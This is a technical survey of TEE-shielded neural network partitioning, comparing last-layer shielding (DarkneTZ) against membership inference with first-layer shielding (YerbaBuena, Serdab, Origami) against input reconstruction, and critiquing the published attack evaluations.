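# Choosing which neural network layers to shield inside a trusted execution environment

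## What partial shielding is and what it is meant to protect

Partial shielding is a technique for protecting a trained neural network that runs on hardware its developer does not control, such as a customer's phone. The device runs one part of the network inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the processor. The rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read or alter the TEE's memory and code. The remainder of the network runs on the untrusted side, which consists of the ordinary operating system, memory, CPU and graphics processor (GPU), all of which an attacker may control. The weights and computation inside the TEE are the shielded part of the network, and those outside are the exposed part. Research papers often call the technique TEE-shielded DNN (deep neural network) partition. Proposals differ mainly in which part they shield.

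### Layers, weights and fine-tuning

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and turns it into another. In an image classifier the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score for each class. The numbers that one layer passes to the next for a given input are its activations. What a layer does to its input depends on its weights, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed once the network is in use. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, which describes a partial-shielding system for phones and other small devices, write the step as

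aˡ = f(wˡaˡ⁻¹ + bˡ)

where aˡ is the activation of layer l, aˡ⁻¹ the activation of the layer before it, wˡ the weights, bˡ a set of added constants and f a simple non-linear function. Many image classifiers use ReLU for f, which turns every negative number into zero and has no weights of its own. The multiplication in front of it is usually a convolution, which slides small grids of weights across the image. Some papers count a convolution and its ReLU as one layer, others as two.

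Each layer in such a chain needs only the previous layer's activation, so the network is easy to split. The device can compute layers 1 to l on the untrusted side, copy aˡ into the TEE and compute the remaining layers there. An attacker who controls the untrusted side then has the weights of layers 1 to l and every activation that crosses the boundary.

Developers usually build an image classifier by downloading a free, public pretrained model, replacing its last layer with one that fits their own classes, and continuing to train it on their own data. This is called fine-tuning, and attack papers call the resulting private network the victim model. Fine-tuning saves data and computing time, but it gives attackers a head start because they can download the same public model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models inside mobile apps, describes an attack that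 identified the public model behind an app's classifier and used a close copy to craft inputs that the app would misclassify. It worked on 38 of 53 Android apps with fine-tuned models.

### What a TEE guarantees

*Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) lists what a TEE typically offers a model developer. Other software on the device, including the operating system, cannot tamper with code running inside the TEE. A remote party can check which code the TEE has loaded, which is called remote attestation. Outside software cannot read or change data in use inside the TEE, and that data leaves only in encrypted form.

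The usual TEE on phones is Arm's TrustZone, which maintains a Secure world and a Normal world on the same processor. Android or another full operating system runs in the Normal world along with the apps, while a small separate kernel runs trusted applications in the Secure world. Hardware controllers restrict which memory and peripherals the Normal world can access. The two worlds exchange data through buffers in ordinary memory, so a trusted application has to encrypt anything confidential that it places there. TrustZone support does not guarantee that the two worlds' memory is separated. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that the Raspberry Pi 3 Model B, a popular hobbyist computer, supports some TrustZone operations but lacks the controller needed for this separation.

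Work on partial shielding generally assumes that the TEE's security guarantees hold. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of partial-shielding schemes, treats everything inside the TEE as secure and leaves side channels out of scope. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing, power draw or memory access pattern, from which an attacker can infer secrets. VanNostrand and colleagues also exclude attacks on the hardware and tampering before the device starts up.

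How much this leaves out depends on whether the secret is the input or the model. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, argue that many side channels are a minor concern for neural networks, because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. They concede that Spectre-type speculative-execution attacks had damaged SGX, Intel's TEE for PC processors. Their argument doesn't extend to protecting the model. Attackers have inferred model architectures from power and cache measurements, according to Huang and colleagues. A leaked architecture matters little when comparing placement rules, because Zhang and colleagues already assume the attacker may know it. A side channel that leaked the shielded weights would defeat any of the rules.

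### Why owners split a model

Putting the whole network inside the TEE is the obvious solution, and the objections to it are speed and memory.

The slowdown usually cited is about 50 times, a figure that goes back to Tramèr and Boneh's 2018 measurements. They ran MobileNet, a small image classifier, at 16 images a second in an SGX enclave on a desktop CPU and at 900 a second without protection on an Nvidia TITAN XP graphics card. Zhang and colleagues cite this work for an increase in latency of up to 50 times, but the original figure is a throughput ratio from a desktop machine. It also combines the slowdown from the enclave with the difference in speed between a single CPU thread and a high-end GPU of a kind that phones don't have.

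The usual reference for TEE memory limits is the test board in *DarkneTZ*, a HiKey 960 with 16 MiB of secure memory, equal to about 0.4% of its 4 GB of ordinary memory. The trusted application got 14 MiB of the secure memory. A year earlier, VanNostrand and colleagues had reported a tighter limit of roughly 7 MB for each trusted application under OP-TEE, an open-source TEE system, while MobileNet-v2 needed 630 MB to run.

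Phones have far more memory today, but they still reserve little of it for the TEE. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing mobile devices set aside a limited amount of secure memory at start-up and leave the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip's neural network accelerator, in the Normal world. This works for storing keys, an older use of TrustZone, but not for running a language model. Llama 3.1 8B needs 7.5 GB for its weights even when they are compressed to 8 bits each. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total memory of commodity smartphones at 24 GB or less, so permanently reserving that much would leave too little for everything else. Wu and colleagues also found a large speed gap on a development board. With a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments), Llama 3.1 8B needed 30.06 seconds of computation before its first output token on the CPU in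 the Secure world, and 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the Normal world. This ratio of about 15 is a fairer estimate for small devices than the figure of 50, but it also compares two kinds of processor and comes from one model on one board.

Microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances, have even less secure memory. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices (2026)* reports that TrustZone-M, the version of Arm's TrustZone for these chips, provides tens of kilobytes, which is generally too little to hold a full network.

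Recent Android phones can also isolate workloads with pKVM, a protected hypervisor that keeps a virtual machine's memory and devices apart from the main Android system, as described in the Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture*. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025) announced that August that pKVM had received SESIP Level 5 security certification, and it lists on-device AI among the workloads pKVM should support. Research prototypes have also let TrustZone use the NPU, and in Wang and colleagues' tests a whole language model inside the TEE then took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first token than an unprotected one. The case for splitting a model therefore depends on what ordinary devices let a developer do, and it is strongest on microcontrollers and on phones whose accelerator stays outside the TEE.

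Splitting the network also has drawbacks. The TEE must still hold the software that runs its part of the network, which adds to the code that everyone has to trust, and the computation stalls each time it crosses between the TEE and the untrusted environment.

### Three assets and their adversaries

"Model privacy" can mean several things, and a design that protects one may do nothing for another.

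The weights, and the abilities they give the network, are the developer's property. The adversary is whoever controls the device, which Mo and colleagues say could be the actual user, malicious software or a compromised operating system. These attackers need no special equipment. Huang and colleagues describe tools that unpack an app and look for model files by extensions such as .tflite, and others that wait for the app to decrypt its model and then copy it from memory. They consider these attacks practical because attackers can take their time on their own devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that half of the defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

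The same adversary also threatens the privacy of the training data, but the harm falls on the people the data describes. Networks tend to memorise details of their training examples that are irrelevant to the task. If a clinic trains a skin-lesion classifier on its patients' photographs, anyone who can establish that a particular photograph was in the training set learns that the person in it was a patient there.

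The user's input is the photograph or text submitted for a prediction. It needs protection mainly when the network runs on someone else's cloud server or nearby edge server, where the adversary is the server's host. The weights may not be secret in this setting. Tramèr and Boneh's system sends the heavy multiplications, weights included, to an untrusted GPU and masks only the activations. It can hide the input from the server completely but exposes the model, so Zhang and colleagues excluded it from a benchmark on model stealing. A compromised phone can also spy on its user. Wu and colleagues try to protect chat histories and screen contents from such a phone, but they acknowledge that a TEE cannot protect an input that an ordinary app handles first.

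### The attacks and the two baselines

Huang and colleagues use "model stealing" for any theft of a model, including the copying of a file. In the partial-shielding literature, though, the term usually covers only attacks that assemble a surrogate model from public weights and whatever weights the device exposes, then train it on the victim model's answers to a set of queries. Success is measured by the surrogate's accuracy on test data, so an attacker can succeed without recovering the exact shielded weights.

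Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in the victim model's training data. When members and non-members are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees its weights or activations.

A classifier computes a confidence score for every class, and these scores can reveal which examples it was trained on, because a model is often more confident on those examples. Many designs therefore assume label-only output, where the device returns only the predicted class. To test how realistic this is, Zhang and colleagues checked the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common tasks, and all 24 showed only the label. However, an attacker may be able to read scores that an app doesn't display. The last layer produces the scores, so the device can keep them secret only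 if that layer runs inside the TEE.

Attack results are judged against two baselines. The no-shield baseline is the result when every weight is exposed. The whole-model baseline is the result when the entire network sits inside the TEE and only labels come out, which is the best protection partial shielding could match. Zhang and colleagues report both for ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With no shield, the attacker has the victim model itself, which is 81.63% accurate. With the whole model shielded, the attacker's surrogate reached 15.41% accuracy. For membership inference, the figures were 82.75% with no shield and 50.00% with the whole model shielded. The 15.41% depends on the experimenters' limit on queries, which was below 1% of the size of the training set. An attacker with more queries could expect a better surrogate.

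### The placement rules on a four-layer network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the main design families on a toy network with a convolution (Conv1), a ReLU (ReLU1), a second convolution (Conv2) and a second ReLU (ReLU2). One family, which relies more on disguise than on placement, shields both ReLUs and scrambles the convolutions' weights before exposing them. The placement rules divide the network as follows.

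- Shielding the last layers puts Conv2 and ReLU2 inside the TEE and leaves Conv1 and ReLU1 exposed.
- If the rule is to shield the first layers, Conv1 and ReLU1 go inside, and the rest of the computation happens in the open.
- A rule that shields intermediate or randomly chosen layers might pick ReLU1 and Conv2.
- Shielding the largest weights cuts through the layers: the weights of Conv1 and Conv2 with the greatest absolute values go inside together with both ReLUs, and the smaller weights stay out.
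- The rule based on difference from the public model compares Conv1 and Conv2 with their public counterparts and shields the tensor (a block of weights, here all those of one convolution) that fine-tuning has changed more.

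## Shielding the last layers to hide training-data membership

In 2020, Mo and colleagues built DarkneTZ, which runs a network's last layers inside TrustZone, mainly to stop membership inference. They reported that with a single layer shielded, the strongest attack of the time did no better than random guessing, and computing time rose by about 3%. The overhead figure is credible, but the privacy result is weaker than it looks because the attack they tested ignored information that a real attacker would have.

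### The argument for the last layers

The first layers of an image classifier tend to learn general features, such as colours, that help with almost any picture, while the last layers learn features specific to the developer's own classes. Mo and colleagues reasoned that the last layers would therefore reveal more about individual training examples.

Direct evidence for shielding the last layers came from *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), which presents a white-box membership attack based on gradients. A classifier's loss on a record measures how wrong its answer is, given the true label. The gradient of the loss shows how far, and in which direction, each weight would have to move to improve the answer. Training adjusts the weights until the gradients on the training records are close to zero, so an unusually small gradient suggests that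 a record was in the training data.

Nasr and colleagues ran the attack on AlexNet, an older image classifier with five convolutional layers and one final layer, trained on CIFAR-100. Using the output of one layer at a time, the attack was 74.6% accurate with the last layer, 74.1% with the second-to-last and 72.9% with the third-to-last. Using gradients instead, it was 75.1% accurate with the last layer and 74.6%, 73.5% and 72.6% with the three before it. Leakage rises only slightly towards the output, and these figures suggest that hiding the last layer would reduce the attack's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

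The last layer is also small. Mo and colleagues found that 16 MiB of secure memory, a typical amount, could hold at least the last layer of practical networks. The fit was tighter on a board with 5 MiB, where an output layer for 1,000 classes took up 4 MiB.

Hiding a layer also leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The main alternative is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Mo and colleagues cite accuracy losses of 5% to 10% from this noise on a set of handwritten digits, and of around 20% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, when the noise is heavy.

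### How DarkneTZ runs a split network

DarkneTZ has a client application on the untrusted side and a trusted application in the Secure world. The model's owner chooses a split point l for a network with L layers. A prediction then goes as follows.

1. The client application loads the weights of layers 1 to l into ordinary memory. It passes the remaining layers, which the device stores in encrypted form, to the trusted application, which decrypts them with a key held in the TEE.
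2. The client application computes layers 1 to l and leaves the activation aˡ in shared memory, where the trusted application collects it to compute layers l+1 to L.
3. The trusted application normalises the final output aᴸ, to limit what the scores reveal about membership, and returns the result through shared memory. Mo and colleagues do not give the formula for this normalisation.

DarkneTZ can also fine-tune the network on the device, which requires a backward pass. The client application supplies the true label y. The trusted application computes the loss ℒ(aᴸ, y), works back through its own layers from L to l+1, and passes the result out so that the client application can continue from layer l down to layer 1. Each layer then updates its weights by the rule

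wˡ ← wˡ − η ∂ℒ/∂wˡ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The untrusted side therefore sees the gradients of the exposed layers during fine-tuning, which ordinary predictions don't produce. Afterwards the trusted application encrypts its layers and hands them back for storage.

Mo and colleagues found that, on the HiKey 960 board, shielding only the last layer added about 3% to CPU time and power use during inference, and almost nothing during fine-tuning. On six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the increases stayed below 2%. Filling the TEE with as many layers as it could hold added 10% to CPU time in training, the figure in the paper's abstract. A single inference, however, could take up to ten times as long. Much of the extra time went to starting the trusted application and allocating secure memory, which later inferences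 do not repeat.

All these percentages compare DarkneTZ with a network running entirely on the CPU. If a phone ran the exposed layers on its GPU or NPU, they would finish sooner, and the same work in the TEE would take up a larger share of the total time.

### The membership experiment

For the privacy test, Mo and colleagues attacked AlexNet, VGG-7 and the much deeper ResNet-110. They tested one version of each network trained on CIFAR-100 and another trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. They trained the Tiny ImageNet versions themselves and took pretrained CIFAR-100 versions from the online collection that Nasr and colleagues had used.

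The attack was adapted from Nasr and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-100, the attacker knew half of the training images and half of the test images, which gave the attack 25,000 members and 5,000 non-members to learn from. Mo and colleagues then tested it on 5,000 other members and 5,000 other non-members. Without a shield, the attack could use every layer's activations and gradients, the output and the loss. With the last layers in the TEE, it could use only the activations of the exposed layers, plus their gradients in the fine-tuning case.

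The results measure the attack's precision, the share of records it labels as members that really are members. Random guessing gives 50% on a test set like this one.

| Training data | Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision, no shield | Attack precision, DarkneTZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
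| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Shielding the first layers instead made no significant difference to precision. The attacker could still see the output and the loss in that arrangement.

Severe overfitting explains why there was so much membership information to protect on CIFAR-100. AlexNet classified 97.0% of its training images correctly but only 43.9% of the test images. On Tiny ImageNet, training and test accuracy differed by only 8 or 9 points, and the attack barely beat guessing even without shielding, so the results for those three networks provide little evidence about the defence.

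Overfitting explains only part of the leakage. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110's gap between training and test accuracy was about half of AlexNet's, but it leaked slightly more. Nasr and colleagues had seen something similar with two other networks, ResNet and DenseNet, whose gaps were 16 and 18 points. Their attack was 64.3% accurate on ResNet and 74.3% on DenseNet. They attributed the difference to DenseNet's size, because its 25.62 million parameters could memorise more than ResNet's 1.7 million.

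### What the predicted class gives away

An attacker can exploit overfitting without any weights or scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, use a simple baseline from earlier work called the gap attack. The attacker asks the network to classify a record whose true label is known, and calls the record a member if the answer is right. When half the records are members, the accuracy of this attack is

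1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

For Mo and colleagues' AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the gap attack's accuracy comes to 76.6%. The table reports precision, so that is the measure to compare. The gap attack would flag 4,850 of 5,000 members and 2,195 of 5,000 non-members, which gives a precision of 68.8%. The same calculation gives 57.2% for VGG-7 and 57.9% for ResNet-110. With DarkneTZ on, the white-box attack's precision was 51.1%, 50.5% and 50.6% respectively. DarkneTZ returns at least the predicted class, so an attacker who ignored the exposed layers and used the gap attack would have had higher precision than the one in the experiment.

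More elaborate label-only attacks do better than the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how much they had to alter an image before the predicted class changed, since training images tend to withstand larger changes. On a network trained with 30,000 CIFAR-100 images, this attack was 88.0% accurate, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the full set of confidence scores and 83.5% for the gap attack. Like most studies of membership inference at the time, theirs used small training sets and heavily overfitted networks, so the figures would be lower for a well-trained commercial model.

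Losing the scores makes the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries to match the best score-based attack. According to *OSLO* (2024), a paper on label-only attacks that use fewer queries, existing methods typically need many queries and struggle to find many members while keeping false positives rare. Someone attacking their own phone can easily make thousands of queries, though code inside the TEE could in principle count them and stop answering.

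### Hidden weights or hidden scores

A further test by Mo and colleagues helps show which part of the design lowered the precision. They left the other layers exposed and used the TEE only to control the output. The TEE released the top class, the top five classes or all the classes, with their confidence scores. Precision fell to about 50% in every case for all three CIFAR-100 networks. Hiding the layer itself had not lowered precision measurably further, so the drop seems to have come from what the TEE did to the scores, not from hiding the weights.

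It is hard to tell what the TEE did to the confidence scores. According to the results section, it released them in all three settings, but according to the discussion section, it released only ranks for the top five and for all classes. If the attacker received every score, a result near 50% is surprising, because Nasr and colleagues' attack was about 74% accurate on AlexNet using only the scores.

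Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a similar pattern in MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores without changing the predicted class. On a set of Texas hospital records, MemGuard cut the accuracy of a score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, but a label-only attack stayed at 80.3%. They call this confidence masking and propose a way to detect it. If a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack, that is a sign that the defence has hidden the leak without reducing it. DarkneTZ's CIFAR-100 figures also fall below the gap attack. The proposal appeared a month after Mo and colleagues presented DarkneTZ, but the gap attack dates from 2018.

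DarkneTZ fixes one weakness of MemGuard. If ordinary software adds the noise, a compromised operating system can read the scores beforehand. Adding the noise inside the TEE prevents this, provided the layer that produces the scores also runs there.

That condition is easy to miss, because of how Mo and colleagues count layers. In their timing tests, "the last layer" means the softmax and the loss calculation. Softmax is the step that turns the network's raw class values h into confidence scores:

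pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(hₖ)

The formula is public and has no weights, so if the TEE contains nothing else, an attacker can read the values h from shared memory and compute the scores. To keep the scores secret, the TEE must also hold the fully connected layer, whose weights produce h. Mo and colleagues do not specify whether the single shielded layer in their privacy test included those weights. Adding them would probably slow inference only slightly, since in their measurements inference time jumped only when convolutions moved into the TEE.

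### Replacing the missing layer

Even when the TEE shields the fully connected layer, the attacker has every earlier layer, the activation that enters the TEE and the output that leaves it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *TBNet* that attackers can use such inputs and outputs to train substitutes for the shielded layers.

Replacing a classifier's shielded last layer is straightforward. The attacker runs a batch of images through the device, records the activations entering that layer and the class returned for each image, and fits a new fully connected layer to those pairs. Attaching the new layer to the exposed ones gives a complete network, which the attacker can use to compute scores, a loss and gradients for any record and run the full white-box attack. Mo and colleagues' attacker did not try this, although it already had 25,000 training images with their labels.

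A substitute layer would not have memorised the same details as the original, so it might not restore all of the membership signal. The later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested how much comes back. Even without a substitute, the exposed layers seem to reveal a good deal about membership. Nasr and colleagues' attack was 74.1% accurate using only the second-to-last layer's output, on the same kind of network and the same images as DarkneTZ's AlexNet test, where attack precision fell to 51.1%.

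Mo and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. The difference between accuracy and precision can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points. A more likely cause is that Mo and colleagues' attack did not use the true label. Nasr and colleagues list the label among their attack's inputs, but Mo and colleagues' description of the attack does not mention it. Without the label, an attack cannot check whether an activation points towards the right class, and this check provides much of the signal in an overfitted network.

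### Later views of last-layer shielding

Hamed Haddadi, who co-wrote *DarkneTZ*, later co-wrote *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025). The later paper cites Zhang and colleagues' benchmark as evidence that partial shielding is still open to privacy attacks, and concludes that placing the entire model inside the TEE is the most effective protection.

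Their own experiments also show that 50% was an unrealistic target for an overfitted network. They compared fully exposed models with fully shielded ones that returned only labels, and gave the attacker as much data as the model's owner used for training. On CIFAR-100, full shielding reduced the attack's success rate from 84.0% to 76.0% for AlexNet and from 91.9% to 85.8% for ResNet18. Across all their tests, including some with less attacker data, the average reduction was 8.3 percentage points. Shielding only the last layer cannot protect a model better than shielding every layer, so a result near 50% on a badly overfitted AlexNet reflects the attack's weakness more than the defence's strength.

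These figures conflict with the whole-model baseline of 50.00% that Zhang and colleagues reported for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, even though Abdollahi and colleagues took the attack and its settings from that benchmark. Each group trained its own victim models, which may have overfitted to different degrees, but 50.00% still looks too low. Zhang and colleagues' model was 81.63% accurate on test images. If it was close to perfect on its training images, as such networks often are, the gap attack alone would be about 59% accurate.

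*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) still supports the original claim that shielding some of the last layers is effective against membership inference, and its criticism concerns other attacks. Mo and Haddadi themselves, in a 2022 survey with Zahra Tarkhani, *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, call membership inference the mildest of the three main attacks on private data. The other two are inferring a person's attributes and reconstructing the data itself. Reconstruction draws mainly on the first layers, and DarkneTZ can shield only consecutive layers, so stopping both reconstruction and membership inference would require putting almost the whole network inside the TEE.

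## Shielding the first layers to hide the user's input

Three systems from 2018 to 2020 shield the first layers to hide a user's photograph from the operator of the machine. Shielding the last layers, as DarkneTZ does, leaves the photograph exposed because the earlier layers process it outside the trusted execution environment. All three systems ran on Intel's SGX in desktop or server processors, so their timings are little help in predicting speed on phones.

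### What early activations show

A convolutional layer produces one feature map for each of its filters. Each map is a grid of numbers that keeps the layout of the input picture, so anyone can display it as a small greyscale image. In the first layers, which respond to edges and contours, that image still looks like the original.

*YERBABUENA* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the risk with a photograph taken from a driver's seat. The photograph shows the make of the car, its speed (53 miles an hour) and a map that places it in the Yerba Buena Tunnel between San Francisco and Oakland. A viewer could learn nearly as much from the feature maps of the first layers, but the maps of deeper layers are no longer recognizable.

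This suggests a simple design in which the user encrypts the photograph and only the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE computes the first layers until the activations no longer resemble the photograph, then releases them to a fast, untrusted processor that computes the remaining layers. On a phone, the design also needs a protected path from the camera to the TEE.

### YerbaBuena's three parts

YerbaBuena, the system that Gu and colleagues built, serves image classifiers from a public cloud whose administrators may be dishonest. It splits a network in three, a scheme they call ternary model partitioning:

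- The FrontNet, made up of the first layers, runs inside the TEE. The user uploads it in encrypted form.
- The BackNet contains all the later layers and runs in the open, where it can use a GPU.
- The semantic class mapping unit, also inside the TEE, attaches names to the BackNet's numbered classes and encrypts the result for the user. The cloud operator sees that a photograph belongs to class 817, say, but not what class 817 is.

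To decide where the FrontNet should end, Gu and colleagues do not try to reconstruct the input. They check whether a second classifier still recognises it:

1. Run a photograph x through the network and save the feature maps of every layer.
2. Turn each feature map into an image, and give it to a second network, DenseNet, which returns a probability for each class.
3. Compare these probabilities with the ones DenseNet gives for the original photograph.

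The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

For layer i, the score is

δᵢ = minⱼ KL(p(x) ‖ p(xᵢⱼ)) / KL(p(x) ‖ u)

where xᵢⱼ is the image made from feature map j, p(·) stands for DenseNet's probabilities and u gives every class the same probability. A score above 1 means that even the most revealing feature map tells DenseNet less about the photograph than a blind guess would. The network can be cut at layer i only if layer i and every layer after it score above 1.

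The condition on later layers matters for networks with shortcuts. When Gu and colleagues analysed DenseNet, the blind-guess divergence was 3.00. Layer 4 looked safe with a minimum of 5.24, but layer 5 dropped to 2.27 because it receives copies of earlier layers' outputs. They had to cut at layer 21 of 306, which put 30.3% of the computation in the TEE. The 17-layer Darknet Reference Model needed four layers shielded (20.88% of the computation), and the 28-layer Extraction Model needed three (10.9%).

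This test has two weaknesses. DenseNet classifies one feature map at a time, but an attacker has all of them and can combine them. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may also fail on an outline drawing that a person would recognise at once, and a confident misclassification raises the score as a blank image would.

Gu and colleagues treat inversion, the reconstruction of an input from its activations, as a separate threat. They defend against it by keeping the FrontNet's weights secret and rejecting any input not encrypted with a legitimate user's key. The operator then doesn't know the function to invert and can't collect examples of its inputs and outputs. So YerbaBuena's protection depends on secrecy at least as much as on the number of layers shielded.

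### Serdab and the 20-pixel threshold

In *Serdab*, Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020) considered home security cameras whose owners rent computing power from an edge or cloud provider. They tried several measures of similarity between a photograph and its feature maps, including mean squared error and correlation. After a user study, they concluded that the resolution of a single feature map mattered most, so their criterion is the number of pixels in a feature map.

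In the study, ten people looked at feature maps from 25 layers, five from each of five standard networks, and tried to name the object in the original picture. The pictures came from ten classes, such as cat, bus and aeroplane, and participants could enlarge the maps freely. They were always right when the maps were larger than 110 by 110 pixels. Accuracy was slightly lower for maps between 26 and 32 pixels a side and dropped sharply between 12 and 18. Elgamal and Nahrstedt set the threshold between those two ranges, at 20 by 20.

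The estimate is rough because it comes from ten people and 25 images. The task was also easier to defend against than the one that matters for a security camera. Serdab's test footage contained faces and licence plates, but the researchers did not test whether participants could recognise a person or car they already knew, or give them software to help.

Meeting the threshold can be slow. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet spend about 80% of their inference time before their feature maps shrink to 20 by 20, while AlexNet and ResNet spend under 50%. To speed up inference, Serdab adds a second TEE on another machine. Encrypted activations can pass between the two TEEs at any layer, and the TEEs work on consecutive video frames at the same time. With two TEEs and a GPU, Serdab processed video 3.2 to 4.7 times as fast as a single TEE running the whole network.

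### A 224-by-224 image in VGG-16

VGG-16 is a standard image classifier with 13 convolutions and three fully connected layers. It is a convenient example because only its five max-pooling steps reduce the resolution, by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block. The input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The last column gives the multiplications up to each pooling step as a share of the network's total.

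| After pooling step | Convolutions so far | Size of one feature map | Feature maps | Numbers in the activation | Share of multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 | 13% |
| 2 | 4 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 401,408 | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 90% |
| 5 | 13 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 | 99% |

The third pooling step leaves maps of 28 by 28, still too large for Serdab's rule. The fourth leaves maps of 14 by 14, so it is the first layer that satisfies the rule. By then the TEE has done 90% of the multiplications, so a GPU can speed up only the remaining 10%.

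The table also shows why resolution is a poor measure of how much information an activation holds. Each map gets smaller, but the number of maps grows. After the third pooling step the activation contains more numbers than the photograph did, and after the fourth it still contains two-thirds as many. Software can use all 512 of the 14-by-14 maps at once, even though any single map looks like a smudge to a person.

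### Origami and the attack that failed at layer 3

Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, cut VGG-16 much earlier, after the second pooling step. Their system, Origami, also avoids computing the first convolutions inside the TEE. It borrows a method from Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom. The TEE adds random numbers r to an activation x and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights W:

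W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

The TEE has computed Wr in advance, so it subtracts Wr to recover Wx. It then applies the ReLU, since the masking works only for linear steps. After the cut, the GPU computes the remaining layers on unmasked activations. Compared with running all of VGG-16 in the TEE, Origami was 12.7 times as fast, Slalom, which masks every layer, was 10 times as fast, and computing the first six layers entirely inside the TEE was about 4 times as fast.

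Narra and colleagues chose where to stop shielding by testing at which layers an attacker could reconstruct the input. For each layer, they trained a generator network on pairs of photographs and activations to reconstruct the photograph, along with a second network to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, on which 0 means that two images share no structure. With pooling steps counted as layers, the attack succeeded at layers 1, 2 and 4 but failed at layer 3, the first pooling step. It also failed at layers 6 and 7, and similarity stayed below 0.2 from then on. The researchers required the attack to fail at a layer and at the two after it, which ruled out layer 3 and led them to choose layer 6.

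They suggest that pooling destroys spatial relationships and the next convolution recovers them, but layer 4 is computed only from layer 3's output, so it cannot contain anything about the photograph that layer 3 lacks. An attacker with layer 3's activation and layer 4's weights could compute layer 4 and run the attack that succeeded there. The information was present at layer 3, and the generator failed to extract it. The generator may have failed at layer 6 for the same reason, and checking two further layers only partly guards against that.

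It is also unclear whether Origami keeps its early weights secret. Narra and colleagues assume that it does, and their abstract mentions blinding the model parameters, but the procedure they describe masks only the data, as Slalom does. An attacker who can read the weights can use stronger methods than the ones Narra and colleagues used.

### Reconstructing images from deeper layers

The early work on inverting image classifiers already contained both of the main approaches. Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an input that reproduces a given activation. If f is the part of the network before the cut and a is the activation, the attacker solves

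x′ = argminₓ d(f(x), a) + λR(x)

where d measures distance, R penalises images that don't look natural and λ sets the weight of that penalty. This approach requires the weights of f. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to turn activations back into images, which requires only matching pairs. Gu and colleagues designed YerbaBuena with both in mind.

Later attacks mostly improved on R, the attacker's knowledge of what images look like. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) traces this from a simple smoothness penalty to pretrained networks that keep the search among realistic images. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) guide the search with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They attacked two widely used image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, at several depths down to the last layer, and report better reconstructions from deep layers than earlier attacks. The attack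 also worked against two defences that train the network to produce activations that reveal less about the input. They tested only ten images from each of three collections, and the attacker knew the encoder's weights.

The 20-pixel rule also transfers badly to newer networks such as these encoders. The main CLIP model in the tests is a vision transformer, which cuts a 224-by-224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by 768 numbers. The first layer therefore already produces a 14-by-14 grid, and Serdab's threshold would let the activations leave the TEE immediately. But a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours also consists of 768 numbers, so this first step need not lose any information.

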